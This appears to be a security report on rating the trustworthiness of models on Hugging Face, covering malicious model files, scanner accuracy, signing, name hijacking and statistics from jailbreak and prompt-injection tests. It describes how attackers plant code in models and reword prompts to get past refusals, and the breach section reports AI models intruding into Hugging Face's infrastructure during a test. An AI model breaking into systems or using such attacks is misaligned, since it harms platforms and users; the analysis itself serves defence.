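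Such attacks appear to be very rare. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads in total. The scan checked only for particular methods of attack, so it could have missed other malicious models on the hub.

Custom Python code is a more common exception to the protection safetensors gives. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* found custom Python files in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74 percent). Once a developer turns on `trust_remote_code`, this code runs with the developer's permissions.

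Scanners for model files are little help here. The same study ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on the repositories, and none reported anything in the code that would run on loading. These tools mainly inspect stored model files, so this doesn't show that the code was safe. Bandit, a general checker for Python code, found at least one weakness in 7.7 percent of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. But 78 percent of its findings there concerned `assert`, a statement developers commonly use to test assumptions, so the figure mostly reflects coding style.

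A case from November 2026 shows why this gap matters. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises research by JFrog on an account that published a fake Llama model whose Python files stole credentials. Anyone who loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` switched on would have run that code before the program read any weights. Five hours later the account published another model, with no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

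The setting can also fail. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. They allowed a malicious repository to run code on any machine that loaded it, even if the developer had chosen the setting meant to block custom code.

A format that stores data instead of instructions can still be unsafe. Safetensors is easier to secure than formats that describe a whole model because it holds only weights. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in Keras, a machine-learning framework, and Skops, a library for sharing models. All six let a file run code on loading. Both projects store a model's structure as JSON, a plain text format, but their software didn't tightly restrict how that text was turned back into Python objects. A criterion that gives points for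 any format other than pickle would have missed these flaws, which the developers have since fixed.

### Error rates on files with known labels

Ali and Case compared scanners on PickleBall's published collection of 252 benign and 84 malicious files. In the table, a false alarm is a benign file the tool flagged, and a miss is a malicious file it did not flag.

| Tool | False alarms (of 252) | Misses (of 84) | Precision | Recall |
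|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 16 | 9 | 82% | 89% |
| PickleScan | 16 | 5 | 83% | 94% |
| ModelAudit | 91 | 2 | 47% | 98% |
| ModelShield | 0 | 37 | 100% | 56% |

ModelAudit missed the fewest malicious files but raised by far the most false alarms. One cause of these false alarms was a rule for a known software flaw that also matched ordinary collections of weights. ModelScan and PickleScan each raised 16 false alarms, all from `getattr`.

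Ali and Case investigated each of ModelShield's 37 misses. They concluded that one file was mislabeled and contained no payload. Another 23 ran without doing anything that ModelShield counts as harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message. Four were too broken to work. The remaining nine needed Windows or software that was missing from the test machine, and ModelShield detected five of these after the researchers installed the missing software.

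How serious the misses are depends on what counts as malicious. A file that prints "you are hacked" harms nobody, but it proves that its author can run code on the user's machine, and a careful hub might want to flag it. Excluding the mislabelled file and the 23 harmless demonstrations would raise ModelShield's detection rate from 56 percent to 78 percent (47 of 60), which still leaves 13 files undetected.

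Results also depend on how a study counts files that a scanner fails to analyse. Ali and Case report that Fickling caught only 2 of the 84 malicious files, largely because it couldn't read the archives that contained them. Qin and colleagues, who left out files that a scanner failed to analyse, report that Fickling missed just 1.2 percent. Both studies find that its main weakness is flagging nearly every harmless model.

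### Malicious models found on the hub

A collection of known files may contain old attacks that scanner makers have already studied. Ali and Case therefore also used ModelShield on new uploads from 25 March to 5 May 2026. They scanned 105,000 models from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. The researchers then ran the other scanners on those 41:

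| Tool | Caught (of 41) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 29% |
| PickleScan | 23 | 56% |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 93% |

ModelScan and PickleScan did far worse here than on the older collection, where they caught around nine in ten. This is partly because many of the new files used functions that weren't on the scanners' lists. ModelAudit failed on three files because it hung and never returned a result.

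ModelShield scores 100 percent on these 41 models by definition, because it found them. The comparison shows that the other tools miss models that ModelShield catches, but it can't show whether ModelShield misses any that they catch. It is also unclear how many of the 41 were serious attacks. Ali and Case describe only two as real-world malware, and the others may include experiments by researchers and hobbyists.

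One of the two gave an attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it. It was presented as a language model that would need roughly 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was about 10 kilobytes. It stayed on the hub for three days, none of the hub's scanners flagged it, and its download counter reached 108. The other malware sample collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers. After the main study, Ali and Case had scanned another 224,164 models by 19 August and found 105 more malicious ones, including two more that they consider real malware.

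### Why most alarms are false

To look for malicious models that ModelShield had missed, Ali and Case ran all the static scanners, which inspect files without executing them, on a subset of 10,000 models. Together the scanners flagged 565. Manual inspection confirmed that 8 of these were malicious, and ModelShield had caught 5 of the 8.

Only 8 of the 565 flagged models were malicious, so precision was 1.4 percent. Precision was this low because malicious models are so rare. If all the unflagged models were harmless, the scanners raised false alarms on 557 of 9,992 harmless models, or 5.6 percent.

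Suppose that one scanner catches every malicious model and wrongly flags 5.6 percent of the harmless ones, both in the collection of known files and in the hub subset:

| | Test collection | Hub subset |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious models | 84 | 8 |
| Harmless models | 252 | 9,992 |
| Malicious models flagged | 84 | 8 |
| Harmless models flagged | 14 | 557 |
| Precision | 86% | 1.4% |

About one file in 1,250 is malicious in the hub subset, compared with one in four in the test collection. So a vendor could truthfully advertise 86 percent precision on the test collection, even though nearly every alarm would be false for a customer scanning ordinary uploads.

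An alarm raises the chance that a model is malicious about 18-fold, from 0.08 percent to 1.4 percent, so alarms are a sensible way to choose which models an expert should inspect. But until someone has inspected the model, an alarm is a poor reason to call it malicious or take many points off its trust score.

When malicious models are this rare, a scanner that catches all of them can wrongly flag only about 8 in 10,000 harmless models if half of its alarms are to be right. A test on 252 harmless files is too small to establish such a low rate. Even ModelShield's perfect result is statistically compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 1.2 percent, which would mean about 120 false alarms in the subset.

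### Why two studies disagree about PickleScan

PickleScan wrongly flagged 16 of 252 benign files (6.3 percent) in the study by Ali and Case. Qin and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 177 of 706 (25.1 percent). This fourfold difference needs explaining because Hugging Face uses PickleScan to scan pickle files.

Some of the difference comes from the choice of benign files. Qin and colleagues took theirs from the popular repositories in their survey, where the hub's labels for the 9,544 pickle-based files were as follows:

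| Hub label | Files |
|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 |
| Caution | 2,998 |
| Unsafe | 21 |
| No valid result | 685 |

Their 706 benign files were the 685 without a result and the 21 marked "Unsafe". They inspected them all by hand and found no malicious behaviour, so every "Unsafe" label in the survey was a false alarm. Most of the 21 were YOLO models that used `getattr`. PickleScan flagged all 21, but it was bound to do badly on files that the hub had already flagged wrongly. Without them, its false-positive rate falls to 22.8 percent.

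The sample also leaves out the 5,840 files marked "Safe", which are probably the easiest for a scanner to clear. False alarms cluster in certain kinds of model, so the rate depends largely on which models are in the sample. If a scanner flagged every YOLO model and nothing else, its false alarm rate would be 20 percent on a sample with one YOLO model in five and 1 percent on a sample with one in a hundred. A false alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also describes its harmless files.

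But the sample can't be the whole explanation. Qin and colleagues later built a larger benchmark of 959 benign and 92 malicious models, which includes almost all of the collection Ali and Case used. PickleScan's false alarm rate on this benchmark was 28.7 percent. Subtracting the 177 false alarms already counted leaves just under 100 among the 253 benign files from the shared collection, where Ali and Case counted 16. For ModelScan, the same subtraction leaves about 16, roughly the same as Ali and Case's count.

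The most likely reason is that the two teams treated unknown imports differently. Qin and colleagues describe PickleScan raising an alarm over an import it did not recognise. Ali and Case attribute some of its misses to functions outside its list of dangerous imports, which suggests that they did not count an unknown import as an alarm. The miss rates fit this explanation, since PickleScan missed 5 of 84 malicious files in Ali and Case's test and none of the malicious files it could read in Qin and colleagues' test. Developers of a trust score that uses PickleScan should state whether they count unknown imports as alarms, because this may matter more than which scanner they use.

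On the larger benchmark, DITTO caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged an average of seven of the 959 benign ones, or 0.7 percent, a great improvement on PickleScan. But if malicious models were as rare as in the hub subset, DITTO would raise about 70 false alarms for every 8 malicious models, so only about one alarm in ten would be genuine.

DITTO's results also depend on the language model that makes the final judgement. With the default, a version of DeepSeek-V4, DITTO raised 20 false alarms over three runs, and in 7 of them the model's verdict contradicted its own reasoning. With GPT-4.1-nano, false alarms fell to three, but DITTO missed 24 malicious files. These were mostly demonstrations that did no real damage, like the files that ModelShield let through. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no errors. Since a vendor can replace the language model without changing anything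 else, anyone reporting results from a tool like this should specify which model it used.

Both studies test a tool that their own authors built, so their results call for some caution. Researchers naturally choose problems that their tool can solve, and Qin and colleagues' benchmark includes two attacks of their own. Both studies describe their tool's errors in detail, which makes the results more believable. An evaluation by a third team, on a large random sample of uploads, would better show how either tool would perform on a hub.

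### How Hugging Face combines its scanners

Hugging Face scans files whenever a publisher changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. It uses PickleScan and ClamAV, a general antivirus program maintained by Cisco, and displays each pickle's imports. Three outside companies, Protect AI, JFrog and VirusTotal, supply further results. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, looks for dangerous pickles and Keras files. It also draws on reports from bounty hunters, who are paid for finding flaws, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI.

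Protect AI also publishes its results in Insights DB, an online database of security reports. According to Protect AI's *Supporting the safe and secure usage of the world's largest AI/ML Model*, the reports cover the types of threat, how each one works in practice, and detailed findings, so users can see the reason for a warning. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the 51,700 models flagged by April 2025 had 352,000 issues, an average of about seven each. The total depends partly on how the scanner divides problems into issues, so a model with ten issues isn't necessarily more dangerous than a model with one.

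Digregorio and colleagues tested the hub's rule that the most severe verdict wins. With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded seven malicious files and four harmless ones:

| Files | Labelled "Unsafe" | Labelled "Safe" | No final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 malicious | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 harmless | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The rule worked as intended for one of the Keras exploits, which only Protect AI detected. If the hub had used an average or a majority vote, it would have cleared the file.

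The same rule caused both errors on harmless files. Each file had a Lambda layer, a part of a Keras model that can hold custom Python code, but the code did nothing. Protect AI labeled the files suspicious. JFrog labeled them unsafe and reported malicious code that wasn't there, and the hub adopted JFrog's verdict. The malicious file had no final label because one scanner never finished, and uploading the file again did not help.

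The two malicious files labelled "Safe" used Skops, a format that Hugging Face had introduced as a secure way to share models but that none of its scanners supported. JFrog returned "not a model" and PickleScan "not a pickle", while Protect AI and ClamAV reported no issue. The hub displayed "Safe" because no scanner had flagged the files, but "Not checked" would have been accurate, since none had really checked them.

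The researchers tested only 11 files, which they chose to expose weaknesses, so the test shows how the rule behaves but not how often the hub's labels are wrong. If four scanners each wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless files, and their errors were independent, the combined label would wrongly flag nearly 8 percent. If each missed 20 percent of malicious files, again independently, all four would miss only 0.16 percent. Real scanners share many detection rules, so both effects will be weaker. Adding scanners doesn't help with a format that none of them can read.

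Some of the harm from false alarms falls on publishers. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, CIRCL, a computer security response team in Luxembourg, asks how to dispute a warning on its model for rating software flaws. A reply quotes the hub's disclaimer that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis. JFrog describes a harmless test file that was marked "Unsafe" even though, according to its name, any detection is a false positive. JFrog has a commercial reason to publicise other scanners' mistakes, but its own scanner made the same kind of error on the Lambda layers.

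### What the hub has changed since the test

In October 2025, after Digregorio and colleagues had tested four scanners, Hugging Face began displaying VirusTotal results that link to a public report on each file. VirusTotal also said it was adding PickleScan and ModelScan to its own service. This could make agreement between VirusTotal and the hub's other scanners weaker evidence that a file is unsafe, because both alarms may come from the same blocklist.

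Cisco has updated ClamAV to detect threats specific to AI models. ClamAV reported no issue with any of the 11 files in the test, but it is unclear whether the test used the updated version.

Hugging Face does not appear to have changed how it combines the verdicts. Its July 2026 documentation still lists pickle scanning, Protect AI and JFrog, and still says that a single unsafe file triggers a warning. The June 2026 entries in its *Changelog* cover topics such as hardware filters and service accounts, but not scan labels. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on the Skops files, so it is unclear whether they still receive a "Safe" label.

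According to the documentation, a file without a label may be waiting for a scan or being scanned, or there may have been an error. Scans normally take no more than a few minutes, so a label that stays missing for much longer suggests an error. Among the popular pickle-based files that Qin and colleagues surveyed, 7 percent had no valid scan result, including one from IBM's Granite series with 2.6 million downloads a month. A trust score that counts only alarms would treat such a file as clean.

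## Checking the publisher, the files' origin, popularity and documentation

A scanner checks a file for hostile code, regardless of who uploaded it. Trust scores also take into account who published the model, whether its files have changed since, how many people use it, and how well its publisher describes it. Most of this evidence takes little effort to collect, but some of it is also easy to fake.

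### What a hash, a signature and an attestation prove

A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same one. If a developer's copy has the hash that the publisher announced, the two files are identical, but they could still be malicious. For example, HiddenLayer published the hash of the malicious script in the fake OpenAI release so that companies could search their machines for it, and a file that matches that hash is malware. A match is also weak evidence if the hash comes from the same page as the file, because an attacker who replaced one could have replaced the other.

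A signature adds an identity. The publisher signs with a private key that nobody else should have, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a standard tool for signing models. According to Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, it supports models of any format and size. Signing and checking a model takes four steps:

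1. The publisher's tool computes a hash of every file and lists the hashes.
2. The publisher signs the list.
3. The user's tool recomputes the hashes from the downloaded files and compares them with the list.
4. The tool checks that the signature belongs to the identity the user expects.

Publishers can sign with their own keys or with Sigstore, an open-source signing system. Sigstore ties a signature to an account, such as an email address, that an identity provider vouches for, so the publisher doesn't have to guard a key for years. It also records signatures in a public log. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, explains that the log helps prospective users verify the software.

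The fourth step depends on the user. In the example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user has to enter the expected signer's identity. If the attackers behind the fake OpenAI release had signed it as Open-OSS, a developer who mistook Open-OSS for a branch of OpenAI would have entered that name, and the check would have succeeded.

A build attestation is a signed statement about how somebody produced a file. Under SLSA, the framework that HighFlame's scanner uses, it records which system ran the build and what went into it. This can reveal that a file came from an unexpected source or an unknown machine. But a model trained on poisoned data can still have a valid attestation if the publisher records every step honestly.

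| Evidence | What a successful check establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the expected one | The expected file was malicious from the start |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key or account signed these files | The holder is malicious, or a thief has the key |
| Build attestation | The build system's operator vouches for the recorded inputs and steps | The inputs were harmful, or the operator lied |

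A user who doesn't want to rely on the operator's word can repeat the build and compare hashes. This is routine for some software. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, cite tests in which more than 96 percent of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, came out identical when rebuilt. But of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, they examined 198 and found none that recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and processor settings, which the format has no field for. Better record-keeping would solve part of the problem. When Liu and Tsai supplied the missing settings for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another.

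Even an exact reproduction can't show that a model is harmless. Liu and Tsai point out that an honest rebuild will reproduce any backdoor in the original weights. They also note that a dishonest publisher can put a valid signature on a backdoored file. The three kinds of evidence are useful mainly when the user already has a reason to trust a particular publisher, because they can show that the files came from that publisher and that nobody has changed them since.

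### How many models have valid signatures

Signatures have been very rare on Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits (saved changes) in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21 percent. That count included less popular models. It also predates the OpenSSF tool, so the share may have risen since.

Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, examined 128,338 Hugging Face repositories with at least five commits, using data up to the end of 2023. Hugging Face displayed only 20.2 percent of the signatures as verified. An unverified signature is not necessarily a sign of an attack, because verification can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as the publisher using the wrong key. But a trust score that gave points just for having a signature would have mostly rewarded unverified ones.

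Hugging Face's method also gives a weaker guarantee than the OpenSSF tool. It applies to individual commits, and a publisher can mix signed and unsigned ones. For example, a signed correction to the model card doesn't authenticate an earlier, unsigned change to the weights.

Schorlemmer and colleagues compared Hugging Face with three software registries to find out what makes publishers sign. Maven Central, a registry for Java software, has required signatures since 2005, and nearly all its packages have them. PyPI, for Python, de-emphasized signatures in 2018, and signing declined. News of major cyberattacks had no visible effect on signing. The comparison suggests that requiring signatures on a model hub would increase signing more than awarding a few points for them in a trust score, though it was not a controlled experiment.

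Some smaller catalogues have gone further. NVIDIA signs every version of the models in its own NGC catalogue using the OpenSSF standard, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has integrated the standard too. On Hugging Face, hardly any repositories meet the signing criterion, so it lowers nearly every model's score by the same amount and does almost nothing to separate good models from bad ones.

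### Names that imitate other names

A model's name on Hugging Face has two parts, the account name and the model name, as in openai/privacy-filter. A typosquatter can imitate either one. *TypoSmart* (2025), a paper on detecting such imitations, reports that attackers on Hugging Face have published models that mimic famous ones to deceive engineers.

In a 2025 study, researchers compared 1,020,755 Hugging Face models with the 100 most downloaded and found 1,574 possible imitations, about one model in 650. About 164 of these (10.4 percent) had suspicious or harmful characteristics. The researchers also compared the names of 127,011 organisations and found 302 possible imitations, about 14 of which (4.8 percent) showed explicit malicious intent.

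If a trust score penalised every model with a lookalike name, about nine in ten of the penalised models would show no other sign of trouble. Similar names are often innocent, because people who adapt a model tend to keep its name so that others can find it. The study also compared models only with the top 100, so it could not find imitations of the thousands of less popular models that companies use.

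The fake OpenAI release shows why checking a name's spelling is not enough. The second part of the name, "privacy-filter", was identical to the original's, as it would be in an honest copy. The first part, "Open-OSS", is four single-character edits away from "OpenAI", too many for a check that looks for one or two mistyped letters. Anyone who fell for it did so because the name sounded official. A better check would look for unrelated accounts that use a famous model's name and description without saying that the model is a copy.

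### Abandoned account names

An attacker can take a publisher's real name, instead of imitating it, if that name is free. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describe this attack in *Model Namespace Reuse*. They found that when a user or organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same account name. The new owner could then upload a model under the old model's name, and any program that requested the model by name would download the new files.

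Suppose an organisation called DentalAI deletes its Hugging Face account. Programs that use its models stop working, which alerts their developers. The danger is harder to notice if DentalAI first transfers its models to another company. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working and their developers have no reason to update the code. If an attacker later registers the name DentalAI and uploads a model under the old model's name, the redirect stops and the programs download the attacker's files without interruption.

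Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two large cloud services. Google's Vertex AI lets customers run selected Hugging Face models and puts a green check mark beside those Google has verified will run there. Some models with check marks belonged to accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of those account names and uploaded a model that would connect back to their servers. When Vertex AI ran it, they gained access to the isolated environment, called a container, that hosted the model. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the endpoint's permissions. They also found thousands of public code projects that referred to models by names an attacker could claim.

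A security grade attached to a name would have the same weakness as the green check mark, which was never meant as a security grade. If a model earned an A under its first owner, an attacker who took over the name would keep the A until somebody tested the files again. Points for the publisher's reputation are especially vulnerable, because the people who earned it have left. The model page that the researchers recreated had no likes, so a scorer might catch such a takeover by noticing a sudden drop in a popular model's counts.

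Developers can protect themselves by asking for a specific revision. The attacker's repository would not contain it, so the download would fail instead of delivering the wrong model. For sensitive uses, Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping a vetted copy in the company's own storage.

Since Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google has checked daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocked customers from deploying them. In Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*, Garrett Calpouzos of the software security company Sonatype calls the attack "repo-jacking by another name" and notes that some software registries already reserve names to prevent it. A hub could reserve names for every model, which seems more reliable than relying on thousands of projects to correct their code. But in September 2025, after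 telling Hugging Face about the problem, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the risk still existed.

### How the fake OpenAI release became popular

On 24 April, an account called anthfu uploaded six repositories, most named after well-known models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each contained a malicious script nearly identical to the one that appeared in Open-OSS/privacy-filter in the attack of May 2026.

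The copied model card in the Open-OSS repository kept the link to OpenAI's documentation. The malicious script first printed fake training results from a dummy model. It then called a function that turned off a security check on web connections and fetched a command from a public text-sharing website. The function's name suggested that it was verifying the files' integrity. The command led to the password-stealing program on Windows but failed silently on Linux and macOS.

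Because the command was on another website, the attackers could change what the script did without editing the repository. A developer who had pinned the revision and confirmed every hash would still have run whatever command the attackers were serving.

The repository had 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, or more than 13,500 an hour. It had one like for every 366 downloads. Of the accounts that liked it, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and some digits, and 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and some digits. Downloads are even easier to fake than likes, because a program can download a public model repeatedly without an account. HiddenLayer doesn't estimate how many people ran the script, and the number can't be worked out from the download count.

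HiddenLayer identified the malicious code on 7 May and reported it to Hugging Face, which removed the repository. HiddenLayer doesn't explain how it found the repository, but it was among the hub's top trending models at the time, so the inflated counts may have helped expose the attack as well as spread it. The likes also gave HiddenLayer a lead, because some of the suspicious accounts behind them followed anthfu, where it found the other six.

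### When popularity is good evidence

Popularity deserves some weight because researchers tend to examine widely used models first and may never examine obscure ones. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) collected data on 555,755 Hugging Face models but analysed only the 4,023 most downloaded, because downloading them all would have taken too much computing. Liu and Tsai also chose the most-downloaded repositories, and Qin and colleagues surveyed only popular ones.

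Users can find problems too. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 100,000 notices that a model is stealing passwords and reports it. If 1,000 people use the model, the chance of at least one report is about 1 percent. If 100,000 people use it, the chance is about 63 percent. This reasoning holds only if the users are real, have had time to look, and are able to notice the problem. Fake downloads don't add real users, and users may not be able to notice a backdoor in the weights however popular the model is.

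Known cases of malware fit this pattern fairly well. The malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found and the remote-control malware that Ali and Case found had few downloads. But this is weak evidence that popular models are safe, because it includes only attacks that somebody caught.

A scorer could make popularity harder to fake by counting only use that lasts. If downloads counted only after 90 days, the fake OpenAI release would have received no credit for its 244,000 downloads. The scorer could also give more weight to signs that are hard to fake, such as use in established software projects, than to likes. Even with these changes, a popular model could still be unsafe to load. The sentiment classifier lxyuan/distilbert-student is still distributed in a risky file format despite its many users. Popularity also makes a successful attack more harmful, which gives an attacker who wants to take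 over an abandoned name a strong reason to choose a popular one.

### What a model card can tell a scorer

Model cards can contain useful security information, such as what the publisher trained the model on, which tests it failed and which uses the publisher advises against, but most contain little of this. The largest study of the question is *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025), presented at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. It covered the 456,545 model repositories that were public and ready to use, out of 700,072 on Hugging Face on 15 June 2024. About 15.9 percent had documentation of how well the model performed in tests, and only 2.2 percent, around 10,000 models, had documentation of risks, limitations or biases.

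The researchers then studied 7,902 models that had enough information and met two common definitions of open source. They tested whether publishers who reported evaluations were more likely to document risks, after allowing for differences such as the model's age, size and popularity and the type of organisation behind it. The association was strong and positive. This supports the idea that good documentation is a sign of a careful publisher, though it can't show that evaluating a model makes anyone think harder about its risks.

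The third result, however, is that among 789 models that had entered Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by accuracy, those with higher scores were less likely to have documentation of risks. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that competition is part of the reason, because a high rank attracts users whether or not the publisher discusses the risks. The leaderboard ran from May 2023 to June 2024, so these models are now old.

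The study found that few publishers document risks. A trust score that rewards this documentation would therefore single out a small minority, who may well be more conscientious than the rest, but penalising its absence would lower the scores of almost all publishers, including those whose models are harmless. In the study, "risks" also included social bias and ordinary limitations, so a model card could count as documenting risks without mentioning security.

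The study measured whether documentation existed but did not check whether it was accurate. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* warns that information on Hugging Face can be missing or inaccurate because publishers report it themselves. Publishers can also copy documentation, so an automated check for completeness would have given the fake OpenAI release nearly the same mark as the genuine one. To tell them apart, a scorer would have to check the card's statements against an outside source, for example by looking for a link to the repository on OpenAI's website.

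### A breach of the hub itself

All the models on a hub also share the risk of a break-in at the hub. In July 2026 an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its published software was clean. OpenAI (2026) later announced that its own models had done this during an internal test of their hacking ability, and called the intrusion a "platform-level compromise".

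Nobody appears to have received an altered model. But if the intruder had been able to change the files, a model with an A would have been as exposed as one with an F. Trust scores for individual models leave out this risk, which could matter more than the differences between the scores. For example, if the chance of a malicious download is 1 in 10,000 for an A-rated model and 10 in 10,000 for a D-rated one, and a breach of the hub adds another 10 in 10,000 to both, the totals are 11 and 20 in 10,000. The A-rated model is still the better choice, but the D-rated one is less than twice as risky, instead of ten times as risky.

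Signatures are the best protection here if the publisher signs the files before uploading them and the user gets the public key from somewhere other than the hub. An intruder could then replace the files but could not forge the signature without the publisher's private key. Hugging Face's signature system did not offer this protection when Schorlemmer and colleagues studied it. Users had to rely on the hub's "verified" mark because the hub did not give them the publishers' public keys. An intruder who controlled the hub could have displayed the same mark beside anything. For the many models without a signature, a developer can record the hashes of a vetted copy and check later downloads against them.

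## Testing the model's behaviour and looking for backdoors

Someone has to run a model and attack it to find out whether it will help a criminal or obey an instruction hidden in an email, because a valid signature on the model's files doesn't show either.

### How an automated attack test works

Most tests follow the same steps:

1. Testers choose the behaviours that count as failures, such as writing malicious code, and collect prompts that ask for them.
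2. A program sends the prompts to the model, often after rewording them to get past its refusals.
3. A judge marks each reply as a success or a failure for the attacker. The judge is usually a language model or a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories.
4. The testers divide the number of successes by the number of attempts to get the attack success rate.

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models this way for Cisco, sending each one 1,024 prompts chosen at random from a private collection. A prompt succeeded if it made the model produce harmful content, reveal confidential information such as its hidden instructions, or bypass another restriction. On average, 13 percent of the prompts succeeded.

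Tests of agents also need a simulated workplace. NIST has used AgentDojo, a testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. The tester hides an instruction in the material the agent reads, then checks whether the agent carries it out. An attack's success is easier to judge this way than in a test of harmful text, because the simulation can record whether the agent sent an email or moved money.

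### What 10 successes in 200 attempts can show

If a tester sends a model 200 adversarial prompts, roughly as many as RiskRubric uses, and 10 succeed, the attack success rate is 5 percent. Another 200 prompts of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure, so the tester should also report a range. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate one, gives a 95 percent interval of about 2.7 to 9.0 percent.

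If a second model fails 16 times out of 200, its rate is 8 percent, with an interval of 5.0 to 12.6 percent. It would rank below the first model on a leaderboard, but chance could easily explain a gap of this size.

Even if none of the 200 prompts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. For a company whose agent reads 10,000 hostile messages a year, that would mean up to 150 successful attacks. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 attempts with no successes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) analyses such rare failures and separates the gaps in evidence that more data would close from those it would not. More prompts of the same kind narrow the range of possible success rates for that kind of attack, but they provide no evidence about attacks that the tester left out.

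An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Using the ends of the interval instead of 5 percent gives a range of 42 to 85 percent.

Treating repeated attempts at the same request as independent is a strong assumption. Two models can both have an attack success rate of 5 percent, one because it complies with any given harmful request 5 percent of the time, and the other because it always complies with 5 percent of the requests and never with the rest. Someone who repeats a single request 20 times has a 64 percent chance of success against the first model but only a 5 percent chance against the second. To tell the models apart, a tester has to send each prompt several times and publish the results for each prompt.

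### The choice of prompts and the number of tries

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that it makes sense to compare two attack success rates only if they describe the same kind of quantity and each test measures that quantity accurately. Published comparisons often fail one or both conditions.

One of their examples comes from a study of two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model. The study reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own method and 31 percent for GCG, an established method that automatically searches for text to add to a prompt. But the study gave its own method 392 tries at each request and counted only one final reply to each from GCG. A request that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries. These figures therefore don't establish which method is better.

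Repeated tries also change the effect of sampling settings, which control how a model picks each word. The best known is temperature, which makes the choice more random as it rises. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 models under 49 settings. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature.

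A higher temperature made many prompts less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had almost none before. A prompt with a 2 percent chance per try has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 49 independent tries. A score based on one reply at a low temperature may therefore understate what an attacker can do with repeated tries.

In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to a Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. The earlier study that supplied the requests had reported 31 percent for a single try and 88 percent for its best jailbreak. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but repeating the requests seems to have worked almost as well as the best jailbreak.

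Some of those 160 requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in the political category with OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A trust score based on such prompts would penalise a model for giving reasonable answers.

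### Single messages and whole conversations

An attacker can also converse with the model and change approach whenever it refuses. Chang and colleagues simulated this with 96 harmful goals and five general strategies. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, played the attacker, and the conversations averaged between five and ten turns.

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
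| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| Google Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.3% | 25.9% |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
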